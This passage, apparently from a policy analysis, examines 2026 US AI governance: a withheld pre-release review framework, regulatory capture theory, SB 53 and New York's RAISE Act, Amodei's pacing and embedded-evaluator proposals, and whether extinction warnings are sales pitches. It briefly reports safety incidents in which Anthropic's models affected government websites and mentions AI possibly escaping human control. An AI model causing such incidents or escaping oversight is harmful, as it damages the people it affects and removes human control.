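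The public knows about the framework's contents mostly through leaks. People briefed on the meetings told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define that term. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would see the details.

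The public also lost a source of information in June, when officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites the Wall Street Journal for this.

On 1 September the non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) argues on the group's behalf that officials were choosing, without oversight from Congress or the public, which companies could release products. Later that month Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies that join a government clearinghouse on software flaws, the documents naming the trusted partners, and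 the legal authority for these arrangements.

On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the official list. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. The government cited three exemptions for withholding it, including one for classified information, although in August an official had described the framework as unclassified. Perhaps part of it was classified all along, or someone classified it afterwards.

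### Did the companies or the government close the door?

The 2026 case looks much more like securitization, as Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde describe it, than the 2023 statement did. Anthropic declared a danger, though it was hacking rather than extinction. The audience that accepted this claim was small, just the president and a few agencies. Congress didn't vote on the framework, and officials skipped the usual process for making rules, in which an agency publishes a draft and invites comments.

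Company warnings seem to have started the process, but the government chose who would review the models and whether citizens could read the rules for the review. A warning that a model is good at hacking doesn't determine either choice. In public, the companies mostly argued for different choices. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", and that the directive didn't meet that standard.

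Three of the companies did, however, comment on a draft the public never saw. According to Just Security's analysis, large companies may prefer an informal process as long as they are confident of their access to officials. Even if the companies stood to gain from the secrecy, there is no evidence so far that any of them asked for it.

The administration may not have needed an emergency to act this way. The same analysis treats the order as typical of how Trump governs, with broad discretion, little ordinary rulemaking and deals with powerful private groups. It compares the order with a compact that, without any claim of catastrophic risk, offered universities privileged access to federal money if they accepted new conditions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials may not have been seriously frightened of Fable and may have been punishing Anthropic,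 which had fought the administration over military uses of its models.

California's legislators heard many of the same warnings as the federal government, and in 2025 they passed a disclosure law, SB 53, in public. So warnings of catastrophe can lead to more disclosure as well as less, and the main difference between the two governments was how they chose to respond.

Until June 2026, American companies mostly decided for themselves when to release a model, so officials took that decision from companies rather than from citizens. But the public did lose the chance to argue openly about the new rules.

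### Who uses the public route when there is one?

Ordinary rulemaking would have let outsiders respond. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information issued by ten federal agencies. They used AI models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 of those comments.

The researchers found little sign of "information capture", in which companies gain control by supplying regulators with more technical material than anyone else can match. For comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and government bodies about twice as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited 1.7 times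 as many sources as the companies did.

Commenters of every type often cited their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of these self-citations. Thirteen of those 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen the options available to a decision-maker. Their data don't fully justify the term, because they didn't record which policies a comment supported, and a group can cite a hundred sources for a single option. They also don't know whether any of the evidence changed a regulator's mind. Earlier research they review found that agencies respond disproportionately to well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses. Companies also reach policymakers in other ways, such as through the Senate hearings where, by Leach's count, industry supplied most of the witnesses.

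Ordinary citizens are almost absent from these results. Agencies received 13,698 comments, but the researchers left out 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, at least 8,327 of them written by individuals. That makes sense in a study of citations, but thousands of people did respond when asked. One form letter came from workers in the animation industry, who said that companies had trained AI on their work without consent or pay. They cited no research, but they described what had happened to them, which no benchmark would have shown. Tran and colleagues removed duplicated letters like this one because earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules.

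### When the emergency is real

Experts should still act first in some emergencies. Suppose a new model finds a flaw that would let attackers into the software hospitals run on. A public comment period would leave the hospitals exposed for months, and publishing the flaw would help attackers. Engineers and security officials should fix it quickly and quietly, and most people would want them to.

That reasoning justifies keeping the flaw secret, and perhaps the questions in a hacking test, but it is much harder to apply to what Protect Democracy asked for. The government might reasonably hide the trusted partners if attackers would target them, but knowing which law authorises the framework doesn't help anyone hack a hospital. Emergencies are a good reason to let experts act before a debate, but the debate should still happen. A legislature can allow for both by giving officials emergency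 powers with an end date and a duty to report afterwards.

Dario Amodei thinks ordinary politics is too slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha accepts much of this but replies that people designed democratic institutions for "legitimacy, deliberation, and constraint", so part of the slowness is deliberate. Hurlbut would probably recognise this as the law-lag story, with a company head in the scientist's place.

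In September, however, Amodei proposed slowing AI down rather than speeding up politics, partly to give the public time to deliberate. This is a good reply to the critics, since urgency makes public debate seem too slow. But more time helps only if citizens have some way to use it. Under Amodei's plan, outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks, but citizens would have to rely on their governments to represent them. Karpf also objects that the companies would be designing their own oversight.

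### When companies ask the public

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried asking the public directly. In May 2023, five days before the extinction statement, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically how AI should behave. It said from the start that the results wouldn't bind the company, at least for the time being. The grant recipients tested methods such as online deliberation, and in January 2024 OpenAI said it would set up a team to bring public input into its models.

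In August 2025 OpenAI reported that this work had eventually led it to change its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The company had asked about 1,000 people around the world to judge its models' answers, then compared their views with the Model Spec. Their views mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI rewrote some passages and left others unchanged.

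Anthropic ran its own exercise, Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, casting more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic trained a small model on the resulting rules, which overlapped by about half with the company's own. The model showed less social bias on a standard test than one trained on the company's rules, and did about equally well at language and mathematics. Anthropic didn't adopt the public's whole list for its products, but in March 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respecting disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

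People outside the companies have changed a few lines in the documents that govern how chatbots behave, but the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to keep. A participant in Anthropic's exercise could vote on whether a chatbot should give balanced information, but not on whether Anthropic should train a more powerful one.

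## Do the companies gain from the rules they ask for?

Companies that help to design their own oversight may design it to protect themselves from competitors. Some critics think warnings of catastrophe help them do this by frightening legislators into demanding precautions that only the largest companies can afford, so smaller rivals give up. This would be regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

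The classic account of how companies gain from regulation is George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Stigler thought that an industry usually seeks regulation out, and that regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). Many economists at the time assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. But a government can also keep new companies out of a market, for example, which is worth a great deal to the companies already in it. Stigler pointed to the American airline regulator, which had not let any new company start a major network since 1938. Airlines had more reason to lobby than passengers did, because each airline had a lot of money at stake and each passenger lost only a little on every ticket.

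In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained why such rules often have sincere supporters too. He called his theory "bootleggers and Baptists", after two groups in the American South who both wanted the law to stop Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists thought the sales were wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted a day without legal competition. Politicians could please both groups while talking only about morality. In 2023 Marc Andreessen applied this to AI, with worried researchers as the Baptists and company heads as the bootleggers. But the theory doesn't require anyone to lie, and one person can be both a Baptist and a bootlegger. Dario Amodei, for example, could believe that AI might kill everyone and also make money from a law meant to prevent that.

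A law can also be good for the public even if bootleggers like it, so showing that a company gains from a rule is not enough to show capture. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complained that scholars were too quick to call a rule captured, and they set a stricter standard. Anyone who makes the charge should first say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. The last step is to show that the industry tried to cause this change and that its efforts plausibly explain a good part of it.

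Suppose Congress makes companies test whether their models help people build biological weapons. A large company may welcome the law because its rivals haven't built such tests yet. To call this regulatory capture, a critic would have to describe a better rule, such as free tests at a public laboratory, and show that Congress rejected it largely because of the company's lobbying.

### How a burden can become an advantage

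People who suspect that safety rules protect large companies point mainly to fixed costs. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million a year on tests and paperwork. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year, but 25% for a company that earns $20 million.

If the small company gives up, the large one may gain from the law. Suppose the small company would have grown and taken $100 million of the large one's yearly sales, and the large one keeps a fifth of its sales as profit. The law would then cost the large company $5 million and save it $20 million, leaving it $15 million better off even if it complains in public about the burden.

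A threshold changes the result. If the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the small company pays nothing and keeps competing, so the large company is $5 million worse off and gets no protection in return. A company just above the threshold pays about 1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to ruin it.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has this revenue threshold and one for computing power. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Companies with less revenue that train such models must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about each new model. The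 company with $20 million in revenue would escape the most expensive duties, and would escape the law altogether if it trained only models below the computing threshold.

Comparing the cost with revenue also overstates the burden on a start-up. A company that trains a frontier model has usually raised hundreds of millions of dollars from investors, so $5 million is a minor expense. Fixed costs are a bigger danger to small companies if a law covers everyone who uses or adapts AI, because many small companies that do so lack such funding.

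SB 53 also places a light burden on the companies it covers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion. A law this mild can't do much to shut out rivals, but it may not do much to restrain the largest companies either.

### Where experts expect capture

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?" (2024). The experts mainly feared a different kind of capture from the one Stigler described. They worried that companies would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others.

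Wei and colleagues counted how many of the 17 named each channel of influence:

| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| **Agenda-setting** | Influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| **Advocacy** | Lobbying and other direct attempts to persuade | 13 |
| **Academic capture** | Influencing research, for example by funding it | 10 |
| **Information management** | Controlling what policymakers get to know | 9 |
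| **Cultural capture through status** | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people | 7 |
| **Media capture** | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

Warnings of extinction belong mostly in the first row, because they change what legislators discuss before anybody drafts a bill. The numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, and even a channel that everyone mentions may have little effect. Seventeen interviews can suggest where to look for capture, but they can't establish that it has happened.

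In "AI safety and regulatory capture" (2025), the philosopher Thomas Metcalf warned that AI safety rules are open to capture, and that writers on AI safety had only recently begun to take this risk seriously. One reason to worry is that regulators often know less than the companies. Dickinson cites research which found that agencies without enough expertise must turn to the industry they regulate for guidance.

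Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in "Anti-Regulatory AI" (2025) that companies can use safety work against oversight. A company might invent a test for dangerous behaviour, run it on its own models and publish the results. A regulator with no test of its own may then adopt the company's, which would let the company decide what counts as safe. Yew and Judge say that evaluations, alignment techniques and the release of open models can all draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. They also say companies can use privacy technologies to argue that existing laws don't cover what they do with data.

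Yew and Judge describe how these tools can work in a company's favour, but they don't show that companies built them for that purpose. A test that helps a company can also make a law possible, because legislators can hardly require a company to measure a danger that nobody knows how to measure.

### What the companies did about actual laws

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a new federal agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could revoke those licences. Companies that needed a licence would have paid for the tests and audits, and developers who couldn't get one would have been unable to compete in building the most capable systems. Altman said the rules shouldn't stop smaller companies, researchers or open-source projects, but critics immediately suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep new competitors out.

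A month later, Time magazine published documents from OpenAI's lobbying over the EU's AI Act. In a paper from September 2022, OpenAI had told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it in high-risk ways. If officials agreed, national regulators would still enforce the law, but the strictest requirements would apply to the businesses that used such a model for hiring or credit, and not to OpenAI.

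This comes fairly close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. OpenAI tried to change the law, and Time found that several of its suggested changes resembled later amendments. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI achieved. The European Parliament also added separate duties for companies that make general-purpose models, and OpenAI said it supported them. People can reasonably disagree about whether the public interest required treating GPT-3 as high-risk. If this was capture, OpenAI was trying to reduce its own burden, whereas it is usually accused of wanting heavy rules to keep others out.

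In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. That is hard to reconcile with a long-term plan to use licences against competitors. A cynic could answer that Altman asked for licences when Congress was unlikely to create them, and objected once the new administration made lighter rules possible.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 about three weeks before Newsom signed it, saying it would write into law practices that leading developers already followed. The bill therefore cost Anthropic little and stopped rivals from saving money by dropping those practices. Rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta could easily afford to comply. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. It asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with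 a federal agency.

New York's RAISE Act shifted more clearly in the industry's favor. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried that the bill was too broad and could endanger smaller companies. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, replied that he had designed it to exclude them, since it covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53, with the same $500 million revenue threshold. The maximum fines fell to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

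Large developers gain from fines a tenth the size of those in the original bill, which technology companies and investors had lobbied against. Apart from the lobbying, Hochul had a reason to match California, since one set of duties is easier to follow than two. But a company that wanted the law to keep out small rivals would have preferred the larger fines and no revenue threshold.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

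By September 2026 the companies were asking for much more than published safety plans. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators and called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a five-part law.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes rules that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so they would have thresholds similar to SB 53's. Developers would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models and could block their release or even their training. Each company would have embedded evaluators and would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Models above certain capability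 levels could not go ahead unless safety had improved to match.

OpenAI's proposals are broader and less definite. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for common measurements, shared rules for reporting incidents and a way to connect national standards with international ones. OpenAI wanted the United States to lead. It also listed "building an automated AI researcher" among its main goals, although this is the kind of self-improvement that Amodei's waiting period would slow.

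OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to make developers, the services that host models, the businesses that offer them to customers, and users secure their systems. The company also wants developers to pace development together, with government help, and promises concrete proposals later. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a large donor to the Leading the Future super PACs, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They favour limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

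The table compares these proposals with the earlier ones. None of the proposals names anyone to exclude, so the third column lists those most likely to lose out.

| Rule | Who would pay | Who might be shut out | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Federal licences (Altman, 2023)** | Developers of the most capable models | Developers without a licence | A new federal agency |
| **SB 53** | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Probably nobody | California's attorney general |
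| **RAISE Act, as amended** | Much the same companies | Probably nobody | New York's authorities |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Frontier developers | A newcomer reaching the frontier, if evaluators are scarce | The companies at first, then government if a law passes |
| **Tests with power to block** | Frontier developers | Companies that fail or wait a long time for a test | Agencies or the testers they license |
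| **Waiting period** | Companies with the strongest new models | Possibly rivals trying to overtake the leader | Government, if a law passes |
| **Joint slowdown with an antitrust exemption** | Companies, and customers who wait longer for better AI | Companies outside the agreement | The companies, unless officials supervise them |
| **Security duties (OpenAI)** | Developers, hosts, deployers and users | Small businesses that host or deploy models | Governments |
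| **International standards (OpenAI)** | Developers that must measure and report | Companies and countries with no say in the standards | Mainly national governments |

The security duties OpenAI asks for come closest to the $5 million example, because they would apply far beyond the companies building frontier AI. Whether they hurt small companies would depend on what they require. Installing updates costs a small business little, but commissioning an outside security audit could cost it more than it earns from AI.

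### Would a speed limit protect the leader?

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Its effect on competition would depend on which models trigger it, though it looks like a burden on whichever company is ahead.

Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, and both have to wait 90 days before using each new model for research. Both lose the same amount of time, so the race slows but Anthropic keeps its lead, which suits it. Now suppose the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. The rival's models are behind the frontier, so it can keep working while Anthropic waits, and it may catch up. Anthropic's own version of the rule has this limit, so its rivals would have this chance if they adopted the same rule.

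A joint slowdown deserves more suspicion. When competitors agree to produce less, customers usually pay more, and antitrust law generally forbids such agreements. In September Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The obvious form of support would be an antitrust exemption, which would let the leading companies agree on how fast to improve their products. They could then save a great deal of money on research without any of them falling behind the others. Stigler thought industries seek this kind of protection from governments.

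But an agreement like this may also be the only way out of a race in which every company would prefer everyone to hold back but none dares to stop first. The US Defense Production Act already offers one way to limit the danger. It lets the government sponsor agreements that protect competitors from antitrust claims, while officials take part in the meetings and competition authorities review the terms. Officials could apply the same conditions to AI companies and also require them to let newcomers join.

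### Karpf's objection and the moat

Dave Karpf concluded in September that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic and that Amodei would revise them if they hindered the company. Karpf thinks Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic already does, which fits what Anthropic said about SB 53.

Karpf's more detailed criticism is about the evaluators. Amodei modeled them on bank supervisors, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can fine banks heavily. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If Anthropic paid them as much as its own engineers, they would depend on the company they were judging. If they earned a fifth as much for similar work, they would sooner or later apply for jobs there. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron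 before Enron collapsed in 2001.

Anthropic chose METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and isn't meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it.

METR published its first findings in November. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. That same month, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. Shareholders may be delighted by METR's estimate even if it alarms safety researchers, so its publication is little evidence of whether METR would publish something that could hurt the company's share price.

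Karpf is partly unfair about enforcement. Even in his first essay, Amodei wanted governments to require evaluators at other companies, and in the second he asks for testers who can stop a release. But Congress hasn't passed such a law, so the evaluators at Anthropic still depend on its consent. A law that let companies choose and pay their own licensed testers would bring back the problem Karpf describes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. Any such law should probably require companies to pay into a public fund instead and have a regulator choose the testers. The industry-funded standards body that Demis Hassabis proposed in July should probably work the same way.

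Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, thinks the advantage comes from investors and suppliers. He told the Associated Press, in an article that Hürriyet Daily News carried, that the largest AI companies are "creating a wall or a moat within this sector" and using safety as the reason. If they look like the safest choice, investors give them money, and companies such as Nvidia and Google agree to supply them with computing power. Smaller competitors then struggle to get either.

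This could happen without any new law, and no revenue threshold would prevent it. But Rolfes's claim is a prediction, and he gave no figures showing that smaller companies had lost money or chips because of the warnings. Large companies also attract investors because they have more customers and better models, so a test of his idea would have to separate the effect of a reputation for safety from the effect of size.

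Anthropic's share price gives his idea some support. On the day Amodei published his second essay and announced that Anthropic would delay its next model, the shares rose 15.9%. In theory a company that postpones its main product should lose value, so investors may have thought that caution would help Anthropic. But the shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, so some of the rise may have been a recovery. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption, and one day's trading can't show which piece of news moved the price.

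### What the proposals cost the companies

Anthropic has made some sacrifices that no law yet requires. It put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei calls this "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to safety and security, and more than 100 others are following, including some of its most senior leaders.

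Anthropic has been more cautious about the waiting period. It will wait 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants Congress to require. The Straits Times sees this as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. The short wait also fits Amodei's argument that companies need a common rule, since a company that waits alone gives its rivals an advantage. All of these steps are voluntary, and Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, so Anthropic could end them whenever they became too expensive.

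Amodei's position on state laws and lawsuits is better evidence against simple regulatory capture. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for one lenient federal law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be "free to go further in most areas", and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from liability. If Congress followed this advice, Anthropic could pay for federal tests, comply with a stricter law in New York, and still lose in court if it had been careless. OpenAI, by contrast, asks for "harmonized frameworks", which could weaken state laws, depending on how legislators harmonise them.

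The tighter controls on chip exports that Amodei still wants would cost Anthropic very little, but legislators can judge them separately from the tests.

Many people in AI safety also think the plan is too weak. Mowshowitz supports much of it, but considers even Anthropic's idea of responsible practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. On the day the company went public, more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory.

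This is why Carpenter and Moss want critics to first say what the public interest requires. If AI could soon escape human control, a 90-day wait may be far too short, and the plan would favour the industry by allowing dangerous work to continue. If the danger is mostly imaginary, the same wait is a needless expense that might discourage newcomers. Critics who hold either view accuse Anthropic of serving its own interests, but they disagree about whether a better law would be stricter or looser.

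### Blocking every rule

Companies can also capture policy by preventing rules altogether. Carpenter calls it "corrosive capture" when an industry makes regulation weaker than the public interest requires. This has little in common with Stigler's example of the airlines, and is closer to what most worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed.

On 15 September 2026, three days after Amodei's first pacing essay, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Dreamforce, a large technology conference, "We don't need any new laws" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that Amodei wants to slow down, so it stands to gain if nobody slows. That doesn't make Huang wrong. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, which applies to him too, a critic would still have to show that the public needs new laws and that industry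 pressure is an important reason for their absence. But people who distrust Amodei because his rules might help Anthropic should also notice that having no rules would help Nvidia.

Dickinson, a law professor, makes a more principled case for regulating less. He argues that laws about a particular technology tend to entrench large companies, because those companies help to write them and legislators can't predict how the technology will develop. He would rely mostly on laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm. A small company can understand a ban on fraud, for example, without a compliance department.

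General laws work well for many of the harms AI causes now, and courts can apply them without waiting for Congress, but they work badly for a catastrophe. Courts can award damages after the harm is done, but a company that causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage may be unable to pay, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability for roughly this reason. That combination would protect companies less than either Huang's approach or a federal law that replaced state rules and limited lawsuits.

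## Are the warnings advertising, or do the speakers believe them?

A company can profit from a warning even if legislators never act on it. A product that might wipe out humanity sounds powerful, and investors and customers will pay for a powerful product. Many commentators think this is why AI companies talk about extinction. The people giving the warnings insist that they mean them, and both groups could be right.

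### How a threat can attract money

Long before ChatGPT, sociologists were studying how talk about the future attracts money. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises give scientific ventures much of their momentum. Promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investors have to keep paying though nobody can yet show what it is worth. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, added that expectations guide researchers and make their work seem legitimate.

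Suppose a laboratory announces that its technology will transform medicine within ten years. Investors who believe this fund the laboratory, and young researchers apply for jobs there. Rival laboratories start similar projects because they don't want to miss out. The added money and effort make the transformation more likely. This can happen without anyone lying, and the prediction may still turn out wrong. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers who have studied such promises since 2002, notes that early hype often far exceeds what a technology eventually does.

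A threat can work in the same way, since it also makes the technology seem enormously important. But it can also put people off. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described "grey goo", an extinction story about nanotechnology in which tiny self-copying machines consume everything on Earth. In 2003 the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and a leading promoter of nanotechnology, complained in a published exchange that Drexler and his circle had "scared our children". Smalley seems to have thought the story was bad for the field.

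In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named a related problem "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts the exaggerated claims of a technology's promoters and adds that the results will be terrible. A critic who says that Facebook can control people's minds, for example, is repeating something Facebook would like its advertisers to believe. When Vice had Vinsel on a podcast about AI and extinction, it introduced the subject by saying that people predict ruin "when they're selling something".

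Vinsel used the word "criti-hype" mainly to complain about critics. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* describes a later essay in which he objected that academics who say they care about harm often study hyped technologies that few people use yet. The word doesn't fit the heads of AI companies well, because they are promoters themselves. It also applies only to exaggerated claims. If an AI model really can break into a company's network, saying so is useful information, not criti-hype.

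### The sales pitch in 2026

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, applied the argument to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, when both were planning to sell shares to the public. He accepts that the risks may be real but argues that the warnings are still part of the sale, "intentional or not", because they imply that AI is powerful enough to handle everyday work such as email.

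Serazio's claim is about who benefits, so it would hold even if every speaker were sincere. But his own research gives some reason to doubt that the pitch is meant for ordinary customers. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If fear sold subscriptions, companies would presumably use it in their advertisements. Investors may react differently because they are buying a share of whatever the technology becomes.

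The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* tries to connect one warning to a funding round. In January 2026 Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. The article calls the essay a "pitch deck" and denies that the timing was a coincidence.

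The timing is weak evidence that the warning was advertising. Investors usually take weeks or months to negotiate a deal of that size, so Anthropic had probably started talking to them before the essay came out. The company also warns of danger so often that almost any fundraising would come soon after a warning. And investors had other reasons to buy, such as Anthropic's sales and the quality of its models.

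The New Republic's better argument was that Amodei's remedies (transparency laws, cooperation within the industry and progressive taxes) were too modest for someone who thought civilisation might be a year or two from serious trouble. That objection became much weaker in September, when he called for slowing AI down.

Vinsel would probably call the article criti-hype. Its writer says that AI "has assumed a life of its own" and that the companies couldn't stop even if they wanted to, because valuations would collapse and China would carry on. The writer later objects to treating AI as inevitable, but only after making the companies' argument for them. The writer may also be wrong about valuations, since Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the delay to its next model, though other news may have helped.

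### A liability in Washington

The warnings impressed politicians less than they may have impressed investors. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings were running into intransigence in Washington. The mood was worse by late October, when *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and White House advisers had come to see AI leaders as a political liability, and that even officials who like AI wished these leaders would be quiet and build safe products. Republican Senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary".

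Politicians and officials objected to more than the companies' talk of extinction. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, complained that executives such as Sam Altman were taking danger too lightly by asking the world to accept some bad outcomes for the sake of AI's benefits. Senator Chris Murphy wanted his fellow Democrats to attack the industry's political spending. Trump administration officials were annoyed that Amodei had met the president in late September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told officials on 8 October, and says it did so once its reviews were complete.

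Anthropic then confused its allies by proposing a safety bill that would have overridden state laws, although it had broadly opposed doing so. One of its senior policy officials later backed away from parts of the bill. Anthropic would presumably have decided what it wanted beforehand if it had been running a careful campaign to win over Washington.

Curi also mentions a recent poll in which a majority of Americans said AI was bad for society. That opinion is unlikely to help sales, but many Americans dislike AI because of jobs and data centres, and the poll doesn't show how much the warnings contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare people who had heard the warnings with similar people who hadn't.

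### The Mythos case

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of whether the warnings are hype, because outsiders later measured the danger Anthropic had warned about. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but declined to make it generally available. In the model's system card, a long report on its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said this was because of a "large increase in capabilities". The company was worried above all about hacking.

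Anthropic instead offered the model, Mythos, to a limited group. Its *Project Glasswing* describes the programme, in which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and several others would use Mythos to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers could exploit them. More than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

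Within days of Anthropic's Mythos announcement, people were calling it a stunt. Trent wrote in *Anthropic's Mythos* that announcing a model too dangerous to release works "like catnip" on the technology press. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, quoted an expert who thought it "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't test the model. Marcus added that a system doesn't need to be AGI to do harm.

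Sceptics of the warnings had a precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then worked, held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

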